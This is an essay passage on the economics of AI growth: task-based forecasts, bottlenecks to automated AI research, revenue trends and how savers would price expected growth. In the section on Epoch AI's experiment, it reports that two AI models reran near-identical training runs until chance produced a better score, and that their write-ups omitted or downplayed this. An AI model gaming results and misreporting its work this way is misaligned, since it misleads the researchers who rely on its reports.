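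Acemoglu allows for AI that takes over more tasks and AI that makes people more productive at the tasks they keep. His result is low because of the numbers he puts into the formula, which come from existing studies of how many tasks AI can affect and how much it helps with them. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same framework with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about eleven times Acemoglu's figure. When they assumed instead that AI would resemble past technological revolutions, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points.

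Both task-based estimates assume, in effect, that AI stops improving at about its level of early 2024. That assumption has already failed, because METR's time horizons have risen more than twentyfold since March 2025. If AI halved the cost of all the work that people can do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at roughly a third of GDP, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 17%, or about 1.6 points a year over a decade. The gain would appear only if businesses used AI that widely, and adoption usually lags behind what AI can do.

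The same studies usually leave out the possibility that AI will help build better AI. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that most economists who study AI's impact do the same. But the more serious sceptical arguments do not assume that AI will stop improving. Jones and Tonetti allow machines to improve without end, and Benjamin Jones, whose work on research is discussed below, even allows for infinitely intelligent ones.

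### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as links in a chain, so the scarcest task limits total output. Software is about 2% of American GDP. If software became infinitely productive at all the work it now does, output would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3.

They also consider AI that does the cognitive half of all paid human work with infinite productivity. This affects a third of GDP, and output rises by only about 19% (the paper gives 18%). The calculation is more pessimistic than it looks because it leaves the inputs to every other task unchanged. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labor available there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%.

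The elasticity of 0.3 matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is indirect. Economists have mostly measured substitution between capital and labor rather than between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of such studies with a mean of 0.3, and newer papers with values from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for substitution between tasks, because when machines get cheaper, firms both use more machine work on tasks that machines already do and hand new tasks to machines, and the estimates include both responses. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a higher range, 0.45 to 0.87, and considered values below about a third implausible, which would rule out Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

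To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti estimated how automation had worked in the past. They found that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Most growth has come from moving work from people to machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, productivity in the American private business sector would have grown 87% less by 2023.

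These results depend on a measurement that the economists call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines had taken over at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of private business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was half as fast, the estimated gap between machines and people in that sector shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

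Their model of the future includes the same feedback between automation and new ideas that other researchers expect to produce explosive growth. In one simulation, where AI continues historical trends, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only about 3% late this century. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, puts the resulting gain in output by 2040 at 4%.

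In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve relative to people as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March version of the paper, growth is about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040. Newer results in Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk raise these figures to 7.3% and 13%. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The real economy is already behind this scenario, which starts with growth of 4.7% in 2020, more than twice the 2% average growth in American income per person since the 19th century.

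The long-run outcome is very different if even a few percent of tasks can never be automated. Growth first speeds up, then falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. But if AI follows past trends, growth looks the same for the next 75 years with or without such tasks. Whether AI can eventually do the last few tasks therefore hardly matters for forecasts of AI spending over the next decade or two.

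The speed of automation matters much more. When capital's share of income is stable, growth in income per person in this model is roughly

0.5% + 1.43 × share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year,

leaving out a small drag that fades with time. The historical rate of automation is about 1.7% a year. For growth to reach 30%, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, twelve times the historical rate.

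Coey attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to weak links, but the formula suggests that they disagree at least as much about how quickly AI will take over tasks. For example, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the faster simulation.

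### Bottlenecks in research

Machines could take over tasks faster if AI sped up research. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, examines how far bottlenecks would limit this effect. Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper on automation and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, describes research as a set of tasks in which slow progress on some limits the gains from others. In his account, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers.

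Labor takes about two thirds of research spending. In an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Jones and a colleague found that a typical field combines its inputs in a way that implies an elasticity of 0.5. With these values, the most that infinitely productive machines can do is multiply the rate of progress by

1 ÷ (⅔ × h)²,

where h is the share of today's human research tasks that people still do.

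| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| None, but today's machines become infinitely productive | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 53% | 10 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

If AI could improve only half of what research machines do today, and took over no human tasks, the first figure would fall to 1.44. Even very capable AI would not make microscopes and electricity supplies infinitely productive. Beyond the threshold of about half, however, AI does not need to be close to infinitely good. If it takes over 80% of human research tasks, a roughly tenfold increase in machine productivity is enough to speed up research tenfold.

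The elasticity estimate comes from variation in the people on research teams, so it may not apply to changes in machines. Jones supports the estimate with an example from economics, his own field. A computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly as fast.

Bottlenecks also differ between fields. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of their tasks consist of thinking, but to help much less in drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is experimental. A fast software feedback loop could therefore occur in an economy that grows slowly.

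Faster research would then face what Jones calls a double bottleneck. Fields that advance quickly become a smaller part of the economy, so the slow ones determine most of the growth. He thinks accelerations of 1.2 or 1.5 times may be much more feasible than tenfold ones, and stresses that they would still matter. If productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, people would be about 50 times richer in 150 years than they are today. But after ten years, output would be only about 8% higher than with 1.8% growth, and so would any limit on AI spending set as a share of output.

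### Nordhaus's tests

A sharp acceleration in growth should leave signs in economic statistics before it becomes obvious, and Nordhaus (2021) looked for those signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. He defines a singularity as a point after which improvements in information technology cascade through the economy and growth rises sharply. The key question in his 2017 draft is how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs.

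Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which labor stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts towards information capital. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

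Nordhaus derived six predictions from this kind of model, and the data contradicted four of them. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of his paper, productivity growth was slowing when the model predicted it would accelerate, and he concluded that a singularity would not happen before 2100. Another test is whether capital's share of income is heading towards 100%. Jones and Tonetti's data show that it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would take about 150 years to reach 100%.

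The tests are good evidence that ordinary information technology had not started a growth explosion by the late 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about AI that can replace people in most jobs, which did not exist when Nordhaus collected his data. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also show that an economy heading for an explosion can show no sign of it for decades.

### How finite gains could still mean fast growth

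Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks exist but doubt that they would prevent explosive growth. A finite gain can mean very fast growth if it arrives quickly, as in GATE. If the 2.9-fold gain in the worked example took five years, it would add 24% a year to output on top of its usual growth, and the 5.8-fold gain would add 42%. Over 40 years, they would add only 2.7% and 4.5% a year.

The automated share of tasks may also keep rising, with each increase raising output by more than the last. Suppose that AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks every year, with an elasticity of 0.61 and workers who move freely between tasks. The first point raises output by about 2.6%. Going from 50% to 51% raises it by 5%, and going from 90% to 91% raises it by 31%. Growth could therefore be slow early on and very fast near the end, even at a constant pace of automation.

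Finally, a richer economy would build more capital. If the gain in the example acted like a general rise in productivity, and capital earned a third of income, investment would eventually raise the 2.9-fold gain to about 4.9-fold and the 5.8-fold gain to about 14-fold. Building the extra capital would take time, and the gain would still be finite.

All of these calculations assume that AI can do a practically unlimited amount of work on the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI could add only nine times the existing input on each task, even full automation would raise output at most tenfold. They estimated in 2023 that the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so the assumption would require many more chips.

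### Nine objections

They reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and judged how likely each is to keep growth below 30% a year if AI becomes able to widely replace human workers.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | They would have to act together for decades and give up enormous gains | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use and built-up land could each grow about a hundredfold or more | Unlikely |
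| AI takes over tasks slowly | The transition would probably last 40 years at most, and the last tasks add the most output | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work alone | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks, and substitution would have to be difficult | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Statistical agencies would adapt | Unlikely |
| New ideas become too hard to find | Adding AI workers can produce fast growth without faster invention | Very unlikely |
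| People prefer human-made goods and services | This probably applies to only 5–10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labor in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | They are too distant to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Even if each of the nine objections to explosive growth is unlikely to be right, it could still be likely that at least one is. If each "unlikely" objection had a 20% chance of being right and each "very unlikely" one 5%, and they were independent, the chance that none was right would be only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because if intelligence can overcome one bottleneck, it can probably overcome others. They estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, provided that AI able to do most or all tasks arrives. They consider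 any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which is imperfect, more than nuclear power regulation, because AI offers both wealth and military advantage. Governments could restrict very large training runs, bar AI from working unsupervised in courtrooms and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit training data. But better algorithms and cheaper chips would make such rules harder to enforce each year. As a precedent, they cite England's ban on the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the ban for decades, and Parliament had repealed it by the 1840s.

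That precedent concerns the spread of a technology to other countries. Rules about who may treat a patient or argue a case apply at home, where they are easier to enforce. Even a delay of ten or twenty years would be enough to affect the limit on AI spending.

The preference for human-made services works in a similar way. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better, and some will want a human therapist or teacher. Even if such preferences protected a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were only a third, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that AI could raise output eightfold. The economy would grow by 30% a year if that took eight years, and by about 5% a year if it took 40. They rated this objection very unlikely to matter. That seems fair for the preference alone, but combined with licensing rules and the need for human supervision, it could slow the transition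 considerably.

The review's reliability also depends on the growth models it uses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called the review useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that the prediction applies the models outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### A higher limit that still binds

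The sceptical forecasts imply that the ceiling on AI spending will rise somewhat faster than usual. Suppose that society will spend at most 10% of output on AI, and that AI spending, now 2.4% of output, grows by 44% a year, the increase that the Wachters estimate for 2027. Spending would then reach the ceiling in 4.3 years if the economy grows at its ordinary rate of 3%. It would take 4.8 years with growth of 7%, about what Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation gives for these years, and 14 years with growth of 30%.

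A large one-time gain in output would not remove the limit either. If AI raised output 2.9-fold, spending could grow at 44% a year for about three more years before it reached the same share of output. A 5.8-fold gain would allow nearly five more years.

Once AI spending reached the limit, it would grow by only 2% to 3% a year plus population growth in the slower simulation, and would take about 20 years or more to double. In the faster simulation, growth would reach 13% a year by 2040, enough to double spending in less than six years. Even that rate, which would be extraordinary for an economy, would be a sharp slowdown for the AI industry.

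Baumol effects could also keep AI's share of spending low. If AI makes the work it does very cheap, customers may spend a smaller share of their income on that work even as they use far more of it. This has happened with computers since 2000. Their share of income had risen from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, before falling prices reversed the increase. AI companies can avoid such a decline as long as they keep finding new tasks for AI to take over.

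## Whether faster AI research would raise output across the economy

An AI system that was good only at improving other AI systems would earn nothing outside the AI industry, and its owner would still need someone else's money to buy chips. Faster AI research can fund more AI development only if the better systems also do work that customers value. Researchers disagree about how closely faster AI research is tied to improvement at that work.

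### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The software feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might, for example, find ever faster ways to train models but still be unable to run a building site or negotiate a contract. Algorithms would then improve at an accelerating rate, but GDP would hardly change.

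They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A computer can check whether a change to a training program saved computing time, so AI can make many attempts and learn from the results. Computers can also check much of the work in mathematics and programming, so those fields might speed up too, whereas a new drug or a reorganized hospital takes years to test.

Companies also have a motive to automate research first. According to *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), they have little reason yet to automate any other job, except to raise capital or earn money. That exception is large, because companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute need a lot of capital and revenue.

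Whether broad capabilities accelerate along with narrow ones depends on how the link between them changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the narrow loop has a strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 means acceleration, and that each 1% improvement in algorithms weakens the effect of further improvements on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The corresponding strength for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Progress in algorithms then accelerates, while broad capabilities still improve, but at a falling percentage rate.

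Even an acceleration limited to AI research could be short-lived, because AI will improve some parts of model training more easily than others. If two necessary steps each take half of the computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the total falls only by about half. Some steps are also close to their limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

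Narrow progress could still be useful in other work. An AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would help with jobs that have little training data.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to judge whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on this index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

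That threshold follows from two estimates. Across past models, each extra point has taken about 15% more training compute, or algorithms that use compute about 15% more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so keeping up the pace of improvement has taken about 1% more effort for each 1% gain in efficiency. After gaining a point through better algorithms, a company therefore needs about 15% more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. If the new model makes research at least 15% more productive, the productivity gain is enough to provide that increase.

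The 9% estimate of the actual effect comes from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, who reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

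Both numbers rest on very little data. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably too high, and human labor is only one of the inputs to research. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the current figure could be higher. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, it would be 19%.

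The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows the threshold for several published estimates of that rate, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain per point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | First stage of training, for the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | First stage of training | 15% |
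| 3.5 times | All stages | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages | 7% |

On the highest estimate, the software loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown as fast as efficiency, the threshold is still 15%. Public data can't settle this because they don't show how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) asks companies to start tracking such figures.

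The calibration leaves out the slower economic feedback loop, mainly for simplicity. At 9% per point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the money that better AI brings in would have to add the remaining 0.4 to reach 1. If compute makes up two thirds of research costs, each extra point would have to raise output by about 4%. At that rate, AI alone would have raised US output by almost 90% over the 16 points gained since February 2025.

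### Signs of faster research

AI already does much of the work inside AI companies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They conclude that productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, in which AI itself dramatically accelerates AI progress, but are probably approaching that level.

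Automating more of AI research does not speed it up proportionally if people still have to do the slowest parts. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares companies' internal data with forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the forecast task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's systems managed in real work, and 41 times as long as those Google's systems managed.

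Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project by giving 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method better than a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed down training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

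Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. People would have to check all such work, so some of the time that AI saves would be lost. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training and still could not match it. One invention is a small sample, but the newer models' failure suggests that AI has trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out.

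Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment.

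In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since AI can contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress. The October report is the stronger evidence because it includes measurements.

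The most striking sign of acceleration is the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

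AI-assisted research might explain the break, but so might OpenAI's earlier difficulties. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most progress in those years came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives scores. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

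In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. In that case, much of the recent fall in loss is catching up. Averaged since late 2022, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, which is roughly twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. METR researchers suggested in December that this could be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's Swedish-language article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

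Scores on the Epoch index did begin rising about twice as fast earlier, in 2024 for OpenAI's models and in late 2025 for Anthropic's. Another LessWrong commenter, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later, caused both changes. AI assistance probably didn't cause the first, because coding agents were still weak in 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress by much.

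### How many researchers can work at once

With full automation, a company could run millions of AI researchers, but research might not speed up in proportion to their number. Unlike a second factory making the same car, a second team making the same discovery adds nothing new. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models leave out this limit. In those models, extra researchers can be less useful than the first ones, but enough of them could still make progress arbitrarily fast.

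Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Engineers could not double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, no matter how many joined the project, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has similar delays because many experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each experiment.

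Researchers also need to avoid duplicating each other's work. AI researchers could share code and records without years of training, so replacing people with AI might bring a large one-time gain in coordination. But copies of the same model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

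The tools and methods for dividing up research can themselves improve. Trammell calls them parallelization technology and assumes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to use them together. A simplified version adds this limit to the research rule from the growth models:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × (the smaller of R and P)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, R the number of AI researchers and P the number who can usefully work at once. With a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms run more researchers on the same hardware. If P keeps up with R, the limit makes no difference. If P grows only as fast as A^φ, with φ below 1, progress still accelerates, though more slowly, when φ is greater than β/λ. Growth is steady when φ equals β/λ and slows down when φ is lower.

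Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. A 1% improvement in algorithms would have to raise the useful number of researchers by more than 0.83% if the ratio is 1.2, or by more than 0.53% if it is 1.9. The estimates imply that, without this or any other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

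Nobody has measured φ. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

The length of each round of the feedback loop sets another limit. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability can reach infinity at a definite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose that each generation of AI takes three months to build and that the improvement factor doubles each time, so that the first generation is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times, the third eight times and the fourth sixteen times. Capability rises 1,024-fold in a year but remains finite at every date. Training runs can now take three months or more, although companies can also improve an existing model between runs.

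### Revenue and output

AI's economic effect is clearest in company revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that revenue across AI companies has grown about threefold a year, and Todd thought Anthropic's growth might slow to that rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Revenue is also financing more compute. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

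Little of this growth has appeared in the wider economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Productivity can rise or fall for many reasons, so the figure does not rule out an effect from AI. But an effect large enough to change the limit on AI spending should be easy to see.

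In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize, nine in ten said they had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. An extra 0.8% of output would raise a limit on AI spending by the same percentage, and an industry growing by 50% a year grows that much in about a week.

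Part of the explanation is that benchmarks overstate how much ordinary work AI can do. They tend to consist of easily graded tasks, and companies sometimes train their models to do well on these tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. A client may be unable to use a report that is two thirds right until someone finds and fixes the errors.

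GDP may also miss some of the gains. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a study described in the newsletter Import AI, measures the "AI economy" separately. It estimates that this sector was worth about $250 billion in the United States in 2025, or 0.8% of GDP, and grew by about 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. Spending on compute grew much more slowly, from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The rest of the growth came from cheaper computing and better algorithms. Spending rose about 2.4-fold in 2025 while quality-adjusted output rose about 24-fold, so the price of a given amount of AI output fell by roughly 90%.

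If statisticians underestimate such a fall in price, they underestimate real growth. They also miss most of what people gain from free chatbots. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment that asked people how much money they would want to give up chatbots, and the total was well above the chatbot companies' revenue. When a business buys AI services, GDP rises only if the business then produces more or better goods, because the services are an input, not a final product.

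These gaps in the statistics could hide how close the economy is to faster growth, but they do not raise the limit on AI spending. Better adjustment for quality would change how nominal output is divided between real growth and inflation, but not the total in dollars. Companies also cannot fund data centers from the free benefits of chatbots unless they begin to charge for them. A 24-fold rise in quality-adjusted output would contribute to the economic feedback loop only to the extent that somebody pays more for it.

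### Organizations and customers

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a company could have AI systems that excel at AI research while hospitals, courts and factories were still learning to use older models.

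Chan, Winter and colleagues, who worry more about an intelligence explosion, accept part of this argument. They write that AI might become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes generally superhuman. Even then, it might not speed up technological progress much, because running experiments, building new supply chains and complying with regulations all take time.

The main reply, which Cunningham and colleagues make, is that the economic loop can run on one company's revenue before GDP rises. Even if Anthropic's models had gained 25 points on the Epoch index while its revenue rose twelvefold, its revenue would have grown by about 10% per point. That is well above the 4% per point that the loop needs by the earlier calculation, while US output has grown by far less than 4% per point.

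The comparison overstates the effect of better models on Anthropic's revenue, because the company also grew by having more compute to serve customers. Some customers may have chosen Anthropic because its models were better than its rivals', an advantage that would disappear if every company improved equally. Industry revenue therefore rises by less per point than revenue at the industry's most successful company.

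Slow adoption also limits AI revenue, though less than it limits productivity. A business can buy access to an AI model in an afternoon but may need years to reorganize its work around it, so AI revenue can grow rapidly before customers become more productive. Customers will not keep increasing their spending indefinitely without results, however. When AI revenue multiplies while nine in ten executives report no effect on productivity, some of that revenue probably depends on gains that customers expect but have not yet seen.

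## Whether savers and lenders would pay before the growth arrives

Customers cover part of the cost of AI by paying for gains they have not yet seen. Savers and lenders cover much of the rest, and they have to wait longer for a return. If AI speeds up the whole economy, most of the extra output will arrive after somebody has paid for the chips that made it possible.

Output that goes into data centers can't be consumed or invested in anything else. In a growing economy, the amount left for everything else can keep rising at first. Suppose output starts at 100 and AI spending starts at 2.4 and doubles every year. If output grows by 3% a year, the remainder rises from 97.6 to 98.2 in the first year and falls to 96.5 in the second. If output grows by 30% a year, the remainder rises for six years and falls in the seventh. People would therefore have to cut consumption or other investment long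 before AI spending approached total output.

The world's total saving does not yet limit AI spending. The world saves 27% of its output, or about $34 trillion a year, and the capex of the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure is a little over 2% of that. It is unclear what return savers would want before they moved a much larger share of their money into AI.

### The return that savers would require

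Economists usually answer it with a relation called the Ramsey rule:

**interest rate = impatience + (growth × how quickly extra consumption loses value)**

The interest rate is adjusted for inflation, and growth refers to consumption per person. Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount the future just because it comes later. The last factor is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when a person's consumption rises by 1%. If the factor is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. People who expect to soon be much richer have little reason to save, so a borrower has to offer them a higher interest rate.

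With impatience of 1% a year, the rule gives these interest rates:

| Expected growth | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 7% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

People who expected explosive growth would thus require about 31% a year even on a safe loan, far more than the 10% to 15% that investors in AI projects are usually assumed to require now.

Savers who require a high return will still invest if AI earns even more. The hypothetical machines in the growth models each produce goods worth half their price every year and lose a tenth of their value, so they earn 40% a year. With impatience of 1% and a factor of 1, savers would accept that return even if consumption grew by 39% a year, which would require saving 98% of output. With a factor of 2, they would save 59%. When returns are this high and also certain, impatience hardly limits investment, which is why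 GATE's planner could find it worthwhile to invest $25 trillion in a single year.

Real investors face uncertain returns that vary with how much they invest. They also differ from each other, which the rule ignores. A worker who expects AI to take over her job does not expect to be richer, and may save more to own part of what replaces her. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, notes that shares and loans tied to AI could give households with access to them a partial hedge of this kind. Such saving would lower the required return.

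Timing also affects the required return, which depends on how much richer people become between lending the money and getting it back. If growth stayed at 3% for five years and then jumped to 30%, savers who foresaw this would want 4% a year on a five-year loan but an average of about 17% a year on a ten-year loan. AI projects that earn their money back before the acceleration would therefore be much cheaper to finance than those that pay off only during it.

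### What interest rates imply about expected growth

The same rule can be used in reverse to infer investors' expectations from the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that the prospect of growth above 30% a year would sharply raise long-term real interest rates. The prospect of human extinction would also raise them, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see.

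They tested the link between growth and interest rates on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates predicted higher GDP growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. These periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than data points, but surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or they badly underestimated how soon it would come.

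Rates are still low by this standard. Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds at 2.7%. With impatience of 1% and a factor of 1, that corresponds to average consumption growth of 1.7% a year, an ordinary rate.

A small chance of explosive growth would raise long-term bond yields only slightly, though. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that in 30 years everyone will be so rich that another dollar is worth almost nothing to them. A bond that pays out in 30 years would be worth about a tenth less today, which adds only 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield. A 50% chance would add 2.3 points. A yield of 2.7% is therefore compatible with a 10% chance of explosive growth within a couple of decades, but hard to reconcile with a 50% chance.

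Government bond yields may also respond weakly because faster growth makes a government's existing debt easier to carry, so lenders can ask for less compensation for the risk of default. Wachter and Wachter think this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in US yields.

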